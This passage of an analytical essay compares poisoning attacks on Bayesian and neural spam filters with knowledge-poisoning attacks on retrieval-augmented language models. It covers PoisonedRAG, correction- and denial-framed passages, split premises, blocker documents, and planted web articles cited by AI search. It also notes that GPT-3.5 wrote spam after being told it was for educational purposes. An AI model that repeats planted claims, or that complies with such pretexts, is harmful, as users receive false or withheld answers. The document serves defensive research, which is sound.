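The attack raises the scores of rare words most, because a word's score passes 0.5 as soon as it appears in a larger share of spam than of ham, and a rare word appears in very little ham. Smoothing gives almost no protection. It raises the score of the supplier's name from 0 to 0.08 before the attack, but by the end the name has occurred in 106 messages, enough that smoothing barely changes its score.

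The effect on a whole message can be large even if the attacker misses most of its words. A legitimate message with ten significant words, all as rare as the supplier's name, scores almost 0 before the attack. If the 101 attack messages contained three of those words, it scores 0.25 and the filter marks it as unsure. With five it scores 0.56, and with all ten it scores almost 1 and the filter blocks it.

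Nelson notes that the drawback of rare words for an attacker is that any particular one is unlikely to appear in the victim's future mail. To overcome this, the attacker can either include an enormous number of words or find out which ones to expect.

### The contamination assumption

Both approaches need the victim to train the filter on the attacker's mail. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption. They also assume that the victim labels every attack message as spam, and that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025), Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero assume a far more powerful attacker, who can delete or duplicate the victim's genuine data.

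An attacker can get messages into the training data under most ways of training a filter. The messages enter automatically if the victim trains on all incoming mail, and as reported spam if the victim labels mail by hand. Training only on the filter's mistakes is harder to exploit, but an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

Careful users might still leave suspicious messages out of the training data. After reading about the attacks, Van Gasse (2008) remarked in *interesting paper*, a thread on the SpamBayes mailing list, that manual training already involved an intuitive check of this kind. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, doubted that any but the most sophisticated users could tell which spam would harm their filter. People who train a filter by hand and read its developers' mailing list are not typical,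 and Barreno is more convincing about ordinary users, who have no reason to suspect that correctly labelling a spam could do damage.

Nelson also tested an attack in which the attacker's messages are labelled as ham. These messages combined the text of legitimate mail with the headers of a particular spammer. They contained no advertising, so some users might not bother to report them. The filter learned to associate those headers with ham. When the attacker controlled less than 10 percent of the training mail, almost 90 percent of that spammer's later messages reached the victim as ham or unsure. Nelson considered this attack less realistic than those using correctly labelled spam, because it depends on the victim's mistakes.

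### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues derived the best attack message from two properties of the scoring. Adding a word to the attack does not change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Nelson later found exceptions to the second property, because SpamBayes uses only the most informative tokens, but the property holds for most words. The best attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail is therefore to include every possible token or, in practice, the words in a dictionary.

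They tested this on inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, sampled from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. In each of ten rounds they trained the filter on nine tenths of the inbox plus the attack messages, and tested it on the remaining tenth. One attack used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts, which include slang and common misspellings. They also simulated the ideal attack, which uses every possible token.

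With 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the training mail, the Usenet attack misclassified 36 percent of ham. Nelson's dissertation reports nearly the same figure and adds a shorter Usenet list:

| Content of each attack message | Ham misclassified with 101 attack messages |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
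| 98,568 dictionary words | 18% |

A list of 25,000 Usenet words did as much harm as a dictionary four times as long, because it contained words that people really use. Nelson and colleagues thought that most users would gain nothing from a filter damaged this way. A spammer could profit when victims turn the filter off, because they then receive all the spam it used to block.

The 1 percent figure understates the size of the attack, because each attack message contains as many words as a novel. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that when Usenet attack messages made up 2 percent of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. An attack message was therefore about 300 times as long as an average one.

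Mason (2008), in *interesting paper* on the SpamBayes list, suggested limiting how much the filter learns from any one message. A limit of 5,000 tokens would affect fewer than 1 percent of the ham messages in the Enron-based collection. But Nelson objected that the collection lacks many of the original attachments, so real mail may be longer, and that an attacker can split a dictionary across several messages. With that limit, sending the Usenet word list once would take 18 messages, and repeating every word 101 times would take 1,818, or 15 percent of the enlarged training set. A limit would therefore force the attacker to send many more messages, which would make the attack more conspicuous but wouldn't rule it out.

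### The focused attack

An attacker who knows roughly what a particular message will contain needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Once the filter has learned from this spam, it may divert the real bid. The rest of the customer's mail is mostly unaffected, so nobody has much reason to suspect the filter.

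The 2008 experiment targeted 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages. The attacker added 300 messages to a clean inbox of 5,000 (6 percent of the inbox, not the 16 percent stated in the paper). When the attacker had a 30 percent chance of guessing each word of the target, the filter changed its verdict from legitimate to spam or unsure for 60 percent of the targets. With only 100 attack messages and a 50 percent chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified 32 percent.

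These figures come from few targets and proved sensitive to the set-up. In the later experiments that Barreno and Nelson describe, the attacker knew a fixed share of each target's words, rather than a share that varied by chance between messages. Nelson also used only targets with more than 100 tokens. With half the words known, the attack now changed the verdict on every target and sent 75 percent of them to spam. Even when attack messages made up 1 percent of a 10,000-message inbox, over 90 percent of the targets ended up as spam or unsure.

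Ordinary words make up much of any message, and business mail often follows a template, which helps an attacker guess half the words of a message before it is sent. Wrong guesses take up space but don't weaken the effect of the correct ones.

Words left out of the attack get slightly lower spam scores, because the attack raises the total number of spam messages without raising those words' counts. In the worked example, the score of the word found in 200 ham and 10 spam messages would fall from 0.048 to 0.047 if the attacker left it out. This drop is far too small to offset the rise in the guessed words' scores.

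### Rejecting mail that harms the filter

Nelson and colleagues proposed a test for training mail called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before accepting a message, the defender trains one filter with it and another without it, then compares their mistakes on other, correctly labeled mail. If adding the message causes too many extra mistakes, the defender leaves it out.

For each candidate message, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, and repeated this five times. They tried the procedure on 120 ordinary spams and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each variant 15 times. It rejected every dictionary message and accepted every ordinary spam. Adding a dictionary message to the training set reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam.

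The margin is narrower than a perfect result suggests. About half of the 50 test messages were ham, and some ordinary spams made the filter misjudge more than a sixth of that ham. A single message could have this much effect because the filter was trained on just 20. Splitting a dictionary into smaller pieces should also bring the harm done by each piece closer to that of ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned larger ones. Nelson's dissertation describes a more careful version of the defense, which first measures the effect of ordinary messages and rejects a candidate only if it does far more damage than they typically do.

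RONI failed against the focused attack because it measures harm only to messages the defender already has, and a focused attack targets one that has not arrived. If none of the test messages resembles the competitor's bid, a filter that has learned to block the bid will do as well on them as before. More test mail would not necessarily fix this, and to add a similar message deliberately, the defender would have to guess the attacker's target. A guard classifier that learned from new passages would have the same weakness if its operator checked them this way.

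### Moving the thresholds

Another possible defence is to accept the attack messages and adjust the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham, but it tends to raise the scores of spam as well. If spam still scores higher than ham, new thresholds could separate them again.

Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the training mail and used it to score the other half. For any threshold t, they computed

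g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

At a given threshold, g is the proportion of mistakes that are missed spam. The boundary between ham and unsure was the threshold where g was 0.05, and the boundary between unsure and spam was where it was 0.95. A variant used 0.10 and 0.90, which narrowed the unsure range.

With these thresholds, the filter never classified ham as spam at any stage of the dictionary attack, and it rated only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But even when the attack made up just 1 percent of the inbox, the filter also rated almost all spam as unsure. Legitimate mail was safer, but the user had to sort the spam by hand. The attack had brought the scores of spam and ham closer together, not just shifted them all upwards, so these thresholds could no longer separate them usefully.

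### Whether poisoning was a practical threat

Two years before these experiments, Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence on poisoning and noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Companies that sold other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while people with Bayesian filters said it didn't. He then tried a new attack of his own, which aimed to get spam past the filter by making spammy words look less typical of spam.

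The attack slightly lowers the spam scores of certain words by leaving them out of messages the filter learns as spam. Graham-Cumming sent the filter extra messages that had the headers of real spam but only a single random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE", in the body. The filter classified these messages as spam and automatically trained on its own classifications. Each message added to the spam total, so words like "mortgage" appeared in a smaller share of spam.

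Graham-Cumming tested the filter on 6,658 legitimate messages and 3,417 spam messages from his own mail. Without the attack, it caught 99.8 percent of the spam. After 341,700 one-word messages, it caught just under 97 percent and let through 101 spams, so the attacker had sent about 3,400 messages for every spam delivered. The filter's accuracy on legitimate mail improved slightly. The defender could stop the attack by deleting rarely seen words from the database or by not training on every message. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

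That verdict is fair for the one-word attack, but it has little bearing on the attacks of 2008. He was trying to get spam delivered by diluting the filter's evidence, a very inefficient way to change a word's score. A dictionary attack directly changes the scores of the words it contains. In his review, only the experiment by Stern and colleagues tested an attack meant to get legitimate mail blocked, and that attack did considerable damage.

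Stern and colleagues themselves doubted that spammers would use the attack. They reasoned that filters catch spam padded with common words more easily once they have learned from it, so a spammer who leaves the words out will get more mail delivered than competitors who include them. The attack would work only if the biggest spammers cooperated, and each would have an incentive to cheat. They compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people both do worse because each acts in their own interest.

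The dictionary attack removes part of this difficulty, because one attacker can send the 101 messages separately from any advertising. But the attacker still has little incentive, since he alone has to send about a hundred novels' worth of words, while every spammer benefits if the victim turns off the filter. The attack might be worthwhile against a filter that serves a whole organisation, but hardly against millions of personal ones.

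The filter developers took the mechanism seriously but saw little sign of its use. A presentation by the open-source filter project SpamAssassin (2004) listed common-word padding as an attack that works if users train on the padded spam, though its evidence was the report by Stern and colleagues. When the 2008 paper appeared, Mason, who had co-written that report, told the SpamBayes list that the paper's attacks were very similar to the report's and that he had not seen spammers use them in the four years between. He still thought RONI might be worth adding as a precaution.

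Nelson's dissertation reproduces four real emails that look like dictionary or focused attacks. Three of them contain many different rare words, and training on them would probably make a filter treat those words as signs of spam. The senders may not have intended to corrupt a filter, since spammers also used unusual words as padding.

Mason's observation is good evidence against widespread dictionary attacks, because people would have noticed so much legitimate mail being blocked. It is much weaker evidence about focused attacks, which need no cooperation between spammers, give the attacker the whole benefit, and may leave the victim unaware that a message is missing. The success of a focused attack would still depend on how much the filter relied on learned word scores. Barreno expected the overall effect on SpamAssassin to be small because that filter combines its learning component with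 several other kinds of evidence.

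## What mail filters use besides word statistics

Defenders can make a spam filter harder to mislead by improving how it classifies text or by giving it evidence from outside the text. A guard classifier that receives only a passage can use only the first method. Mail filtering is therefore a less useful precedent for such a classifier if text classification was not what kept spam out.

### Splitting a message so that padding cannot cancel spam

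Good word attacks succeed because the filter adds up one score for the whole message. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) proposed splitting each message into parts and blocking it if any part looks like spam. Researchers had developed this approach, called multiple-instance learning, to predict which drug molecules work. A molecule can take several shapes, and it is active if any one of them binds to the target.

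The filter scores each part by logistic regression, which learns a weight for every word and converts the sum into a probability. It then combines the parts:

P(message is spam) = 1 − Π P(part j is ham)

Suppose one part of a message has a 95 percent probability of being spam and another part, made of padding, has a 2 percent probability. The message's probability of being spam is then 1 − 0.05 × 0.98, or 95.1 percent. Making the padding look more innocent cannot bring the result below 95 percent.

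This works only if the padding and the spam end up in different parts. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cuts it in half, because spammers usually put padding at the beginning or the end. The most successful ignores position and sorts words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups, using the same ratio as SpamBayes's raw token score. Added good words then fall into the ham-like group and leave the spam-like group unchanged.

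Jorgensen and colleagues divided 36,674 messages from a public collection into eleven batches by date, then trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next. They padded half of the spam in the test batches with words much more common in ham than in spam. Each filter used only 500 features, and the simulated spammer did not know which ones, so only about a tenth of the padding had any effect. They always set the threshold so that nine in ten blocked messages were spam.

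| Filter | Spam caught, no padding | Spam caught, 500 words added to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Split into word groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression, no splitting | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

These figures understate the difference because half of the spam had no padding. Assuming the filters still caught unpadded spam at the old rate, ordinary logistic regression caught about 15 percent of the padded messages, while the filter that sorted words into groups caught about 89 percent. Without an attack, however, the grouping filter missed 3.7 percent of spam, compared with 1.4 percent for ordinary logistic regression. A version that ignored innocent words and kept only the spam-like group was immune to padding but never caught more than 76 percent of spam.

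A spammer can get around the split into halves by scattering good words throughout the message. When Jorgensen and colleagues inserted three good words before and after every six words of a message, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3 to 50.6 percent. Scattering does not affect the filter that sorts words, but an attacker who knows that filter's features can still weaken it. In the most extreme test, every spam contained every good word that the filter used. The filter then caught 74.3 percent of spam, compared with 5.7 percent for ordinary logistic regression, but almost a quarter of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated in practice, though they thought no real spammer would have such complete knowledge.

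They presented the method as one that does not need constant retraining on padded mail, and such retraining made it slightly worse. After they added ten good words to half of the training spam, the other filters caught more heavily padded messages, but the one that sorted words caught 5.5 percent less, though it was still the best of the filters. It probably caught less because the good words had become weaker signs of legitimate mail, which made the groups less distinct.

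A more serious weakness is that a spammer can remove or disguise the incriminating words instead of outweighing them. Splitting a message does not help if no part of it contains enough spam-like words. Jorgensen and colleagues left disguised words out of their study.

### Attacks on neural filters

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested such changes on six neural networks. They trained five from scratch; the sixth was DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large body of general text. Their main results come from 33,716 messages, about half of them spam, with the legitimate mail taken from Enron employees' mailboxes.

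They found the most telling words by submitting each word alone to one of the filters, a recurrent network known as an LSTM, and recording its spam probability. They then used this ranking to attack all six filters, changing 3 percent of the words in the collection. For a separate test, they had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages. The table gives the percentage of all messages, spam and ham together, that each filter classified correctly:

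| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Characters inserted in words | Synonyms | GPT-3.5 mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 96.3 | 45.6 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 39.8 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 32.2 |
| Convolutional network | 98.9 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 97.1 | 39.5 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 96.6 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 81.3 | 63.7 | 93.8 | 71.0 |

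A filter that let everything through would get about 50 percent, so deletions and misspellings did serious damage. Much of that damage depended on knowing which words to change. When Hotoğlu and colleagues chose words by a neural network's attention weights, every filter stayed above 90 percent after deletions. Ranking words by spam probability also required a numerical score for every word, far more feedback than a spammer normally gets from a mail provider. An advertisement without its most telling words may also no longer work as an advertisement, and Hotoğlu and colleagues conceded that it is hard to check whether an altered message is still spam.

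Replacing words with synonyms did little harm, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms and were left unchanged. Adding innocent text was also fairly ineffective. Inserting one sentence typical of ham into each spam reduced the performance of five of the filters by 0.1 to 7.2 percentage points. The paper gives a much larger loss for the convolutional network, but that figure contradicts its statement that all the filters resisted this attack, and it may belong to a different test. A single sentence is also much less padding than the hundreds of words used in earlier experiments.

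Five of the six filters did worse than guessing on the GPT-3.5 messages. Hotoğlu and colleagues had the model write new spam and legitimate messages rather than rewrite spam that the filters already caught, and the filters had learned from much older mail. The errors could therefore come from changes in subject and style over two decades as well as from machine authorship. Testing the filters on recent mail written by people would have helped to separate the two. DistilBERT's general training probably helped it with unfamiliar text, but it did worse than any other filter when the attack inserted characters into words.

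GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the spam it wrote was crude. It refused a direct request for spam but complied when told the messages were for educational purposes. One message offered a free holiday in the Maldives with a private yacht and a personal chef. Current models can write far less obvious spam, so the test does not set an upper limit on the threat.

### Evidence that wording cannot change

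A receiving mail server knows the internet address of the machine that connects to it, whatever the message contains. Sender authentication uses this and other technical evidence to check which domain, such as example.com, is responsible for a message. Three standards are in common use:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list.
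- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to the message. The receiver verifies it with a public key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC checks that the domain confirmed by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

Authentication makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but it does not show that a sender is honest, because spammers can register their own domains and authenticate their mail correctly. Apache SpamAssassin gives almost no credit for a valid SPF record because spammers would otherwise quickly set up valid records, according to a comment in the *SpamAssassin score file*, which lists the filter's default scores.

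Authentication is more useful when combined with reputation, a record of the sender's past behavior. Blocklists contain internet addresses that have sent spam or that should not be sending mail directly, such as home connections. Other lists cover domains that appear in links, since an advertisement usually has to lead the reader somewhere. A spammer can move to a new address or domain, but that takes money and effort, and a new sender has no good record. A spammer who breaks into a reputable account can use its good record until complaints damage it.

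Filters can also pool what many servers and users observe. The DCC service counts how often participating servers have received nearly the same message, which reveals bulk mail. Razor and Pyzor share fingerprints of messages that others have reported as spam. These services depend more on wording than a blocklist does, because a spammer can change a message's fingerprint by varying the text. They also cannot recognise the first copies of a new campaign, and bulk alone does not distinguish spam from a newsletter that people want.

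### How SpamAssassin adds up the evidence

SpamAssassin gives each test a positive or negative score and by default marks a message as spam when the total reaches 5. Each test can have four scores, one for each combination of the Bayesian component and the network tests (such as blocklists and pooled reports) being on or off. According to the manual distributed by Ubuntu, the fourth score applies when both are on.

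With both on, the Bayesian component contributes between −1.9 and 3.7 points, so it cannot get a message marked as spam by itself. This also limits what a good word attack can achieve. Using the default scores in the file, the table shows an imaginary spam before and after padding that turns the strongest Bayesian verdict of spam into the strongest verdict of ham:

| Evidence | Before padding | After padding |
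|---|---|---|
| Bayesian component | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| Sent from an address on a list of home connections | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Link to a domain listed for spam | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Match with spam reported to Razor | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 12.3 | 6.7 |

The padding removes 5.6 points, but the message still scores more than 5. If it had arrived before anyone reported it to Razor, it would have scored 3.9 and got through. A spammer can therefore still use padding to get past a filter with layered scoring, but must also keep the other evidence weak.

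The same limit protects legitimate mail from poisoned training data. Even if a dictionary attack gave a legitimate message the worst possible Bayesian score, the message would still need 1.3 points from other tests to be marked as spam. This supports Barreno's expectation that such attacks would have only a small overall effect on SpamAssassin.

A sender's good reputation can also lower a message's spam score. Apache SpamAssassin subtracts 5 points if the sender is on the most trusted level of one list of reputable senders, which is more than the Bayesian component can add. It subtracts only 0.1 for a valid DKIM signature and 0.001 for passing SPF or DMARC. It adds about 1.8 if the message fails DMARC and the domain's owner has asked receivers to reject such mail.

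### How much the outside evidence contributes

SpamAssassin's network tests catch most of the spam that its other rules miss, according to logs published by Apache, the foundation that maintains the filter. In July 2009, with the network tests and the Bayesian component both off, SpamAssassin caught 79.9 percent of spam and blocked 0.98 percent of legitimate mail. With the network tests on, it caught 99.5 percent of spam and blocked 0.33 percent of legitimate mail. The average spam scored 24.7 without word statistics, far too much for padding to offset.

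The benefit is sometimes smaller. In an undated pair of runs, Apache measured 79.3 percent of spam caught without network tests and 86.4 percent with them. The false-positive rate rose from 0.31 to 0.42 percent. The mail differed between runs, so the smaller gain does not show that network tests became less useful. Timing can also affect such comparisons, because a blocklist checked days after a message arrived may include senders it did not list at the time.

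Filters that use evidence from outside the text still need regular rule updates to keep up with spammers. In another undated run with network tests on, Apache found that the existing rules and scores caught 50.0 percent of spam, while new ones caught 82.8 percent of the same spam. The share of ham blocked rose from 0.42 to 0.61 percent.

All these runs left the Bayesian component off. They compare network tests with hand-written rules, some of which examine technical headers as well as text, so they cannot show how much learned word statistics contributed. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* presented the comparison needed, with each component on and off, for version 3.2.0, but its interactive graphs required Flash Player, which browsers no longer support.

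There seems to be no public evidence of how much text classification and reputation each contribute to filtering at the large mail providers. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that Gmail applies hundreds of rules as well as machine learning, and they cite figures that Gmail and Yahoo each block 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. Those figures describe whole systems and come without false-positive rates. They are evidence that layered filtering can work very well, but not that a text classifier could do as well alone.

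## How a planted passage produces a chosen answer

A spammer beats the filter once a message reaches the inbox, and the reader then decides whether to buy anything. But an attacker targeting a RAG system must get a false passage into the corpus, get the retriever to select it when a user asks the target question, and get the generator to repeat its claim even if other retrieved passages or the model's training contradict it.

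### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, write the probability of success as the product of the two. For a single passage, this is:

P(chosen answer) = P(passage retrieved) × P(chosen answer | passage retrieved)

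Suppose users phrase a question in many ways and the retriever picks the planted passage for 80 percent of the phrasings. If the generator gives the attacker's answer in 60 percent of those cases, the attack succeeds 48 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6). The attacker might rewrite the passage to be more convincing and raise the generator's rate from 60 to 90 percent. But if the new wording is less similar to the question and the retrieval rate falls to 50 percent, the attack succeeds only 45 percent of the time.

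A guard classifier adds a third factor, the share of planted passages it misses. If that share is 20 percent and the missed passages are as effective as the rest, the original attack succeeds in 9.6 percent of cases.

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues dealt with this conflict by building each passage from two parts. One part states the false answer, and they asked GPT-4 to write it in about 30 words that would lead a model to that answer. They then gave a model only this text, and asked GPT-4 for a new version if the model did not produce the chosen answer. This took fewer than three requests per passage on average. The other part gets the passage retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever puts the target question in front of the false statement. An attacker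 who has the retriever's parameters can instead search for words that bring the passage's vector closer to the question's.

They tested the attack on three standard question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 passages and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, both taken from Wikipedia. MS MARCO has 8,841,823 passages from web pages. For each set they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five passages per question, the same number the retriever returned. The eight generators were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models from the LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families.

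When the planted text began with the question, the generator gave the attacker's answer to between 88 and 99 percent of the target questions, a share called the attack success rate. The table shows what each part of the text contributed when the generator was PaLM 2, giving first the share of planted texts that the retriever returned and then the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
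|---|---|---|---|
| Question and false statement | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |
| Question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False statement only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |

The retriever always returned a passage containing only the question, but that passage almost never produced the false answer. The false statement worked well without the question, and on HotpotQA adding the question was unnecessary. This matters for detection because a classifier can easily learn to look for a repeated question.

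The set-up was generous to the attacker in one respect. Five planted passages competed for five places, so the generator often saw nothing else. To test the generation condition separately, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
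| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber those that give the correct answer. The table doesn't settle this. With one planted passage and four ordinary ones, the attack succeeded about half the time, but some of those four may not have contained the correct answer. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70 percent of the Natural Questions targets correctly. Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but does not stop it. When the retriever returned 50 passages for HotpotQA questions, only about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41 percent of the time.

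Two other choices also favoured the attacker. The generator had a standing instruction to answer from the passages it received, and an attack counted as successful if the chosen answer appeared anywhere in the output. With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, this automatic count put the success rate at 97 percent, while human judges put it at 92 percent. Some of the difference came from planted passages that set the false claim in an "alternate universe". In one case, GPT-4 repeated that qualification and also gave the correct answer.

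The attack rarely affects questions it doesn't target, much like the focused attack on mail filters. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 non-target questions, the retriever returned a planted passage for only 0.3 percent of them, and no answer changed, so an operator who spot-checks the system with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. The attacker has to anticipate the question but not its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the target questions, the attack still succeeded on 87 percent of those from Natural Questions, 93 percent from HotpotQA and 79 percent from MS MARCO.

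### A single passage framed as a correction

Many later attacks use only one passage per question, which is more realistic for an attacker who can edit one public paragraph or one page of a company's internal documentation. But the generator will probably receive that passage alongside several legitimate ones, so the attacker has to get it to base its answer on the planted one.

Attackers commonly present the false answer as a correction, as *ToxicRAG* does. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further. They write a passage stating that the true answer used to be right, but that a dated change in the official record replaced it. They report higher overall success with this method than with the other single-passage attacks they tested, across four open generators.

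A planted passage that describes older sources as out of date exploits the main purpose of RAG, which is to supply facts newer than the model's training. The passage can lead the generator to discount what it learned in training and every honest passage that agrees with that knowledge. Genuine corrections have the same form, as Kumar and Sahaym point out, so the wording does not identify the false ones.

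Zou and colleagues found that some of their attacks failed because the planted passage happened to include the correct answer and the generator gave that instead. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested whether naming the correct answer and explicitly rejecting it would work better than avoiding it. Their attacker knows only the question, the correct answer and the desired answer, and can add one passage of at most 100 words.

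Zhurekbay and colleagues compared this attack with four others on three question sets and eight models. It had the highest success rate on all three sets when the generator was Mistral-7B, a small open model, but other attacks did better against some of the other models. The denial contributed more to success than any other component they tested. Five defences applied after retrieval reduced the attacks' success rates, but some attacks still succeeded against each defence. They also counted any output containing the attacker's answer as a success. This way of counting is a greater problem here than for the original attack, because a generator that has just read both answers may well mention the false one to reject it.

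### A false claim split between two passages

Zhang and colleagues split the false claim across passages so that no single one contains it. Suppose the attacker wants the system to name the wrong person as the winner of a prize. One passage says that this person won a different prize, and another says, without naming anyone, that the same person won both prizes. A generator that combines the two passages infers the false answer.

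The attack needs both passages, which makes the retrieval condition harder to meet. If the retriever picks each passage independently with 80 percent probability, it picks both only 64 percent of the time. To improve the odds, Zhang and colleagues put the user's question in a header. They also added endings that make the passages seem more authoritative, and tuned those endings by repeatedly querying the generator.

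The attack succeeded for more than 80 percent of questions. On Natural Questions, it still succeeded for 72.3 percent against a filter that looks for abnormal patterns in the model's attention, while earlier attacks succeeded for at most 16.7 percent. Larger models were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at inferring the false conclusion. A more capable model may therefore be more likely to reach a false conclusion from separate premises, even if it is better at rejecting a plain falsehood.

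### How newer models respond

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 8 against GPT-4o, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. The first three results are too close to rank those models, but Llama 4 was clearly more vulnerable. The scenarios also covered unsafe output and leaks of the planted content, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for false answers to factual questions. Attacks still often worked on models from early 2026, though stronger models have appeared since.

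Subject matter also affects the generation condition. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that retrieve medical images with their reports. Models with extensive medical training usually correct a plain factual error or refuse to answer, so the researchers changed details that doctors might reasonably disagree on, such as how severe a finding is, which of two similar-looking diseases it indicates, or how soon the patient needs another scan.

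In one study, the attacker does not know what users will ask and wants only to make the system less accurate. The attacker slightly alters images so that the retriever returns them for many different cases. In tests of GPT-4o with one of the retrievers, accuracy on true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays fell from about 90 percent with clean data to 78 percent. On a second set, it fell by about one percentage point. Without a known question to target, this attack did much less damage than the targeted ones.

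### Refusals and changed opinions

An attacker may want the system to give no answer at all. Kumar and Sahaym list this aim as "jamming", and a paper cited in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) calls the planted texts "blocker documents". These texts must still meet the retrieval condition, but they now only have to make the generator respond that it cannot or should not answer. Developers often encourage such caution. For example, Zou and colleagues' standing instruction told the generator to say "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer.

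Refusal attacks are the closest counterpart to getting legitimate mail blocked, because the correct information is still in the corpus but the user does not receive it. A failed attempt to plant a false answer can have the same effect, since a model that detects the contradiction may refuse to answer.

Stance attacks aim to change which side of a disputed question the answer favours. Their success is harder to measure because there is no fixed false answer to search for, so someone has to judge which way the whole answer leans. Tran and colleagues describe a related attack that plants plausible but biased documents about a demographic group. The attacker then uses the system's biased answers to write more documents, plants those too, and repeats the process.

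### Publishing false information for AI search

In most laboratory tests, researchers insert passages directly into the corpus. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, instead tested what someone could do with ordinary accounts on public websites. In April 2026 they published 27 articles across nine sites, with one article on each of three topics per site. The topics were an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a widely discussed subject. Each article contained distinctive details that the researchers could recognise if an AI system repeated them. Every day for a week, they then questioned ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

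Eight of the ten services cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. The other two topics did much less well:

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only answers given on or after the day a service first cited an article on that topic. Across all 1,004 answers from the week, 17.5 percent cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent repeated a planted detail. Services therefore often retrieved an article but left out its distinctive claims.

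Nothing else on the web described the invented concept, which gave it an unusual advantage. Answers about the opinion topic could draw on many existing pages. Questions about the product also included requests for comparisons and recommendations, which may have brought in pages about real products. With one topic of each kind, Liu and colleagues could not isolate the cause. But the experiment is much better evidence that an outsider can supply an answer where none exists than that an outsider can replace an established one.

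To check that the result for the first invented concept was not a fluke, they tried ten more invented topics with three posts each. Nine of the topics appeared in answers from at least one service, and a typical topic got citations from five of the ten services. Overall, 32.4 percent of 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8 percent repeated a planted detail.

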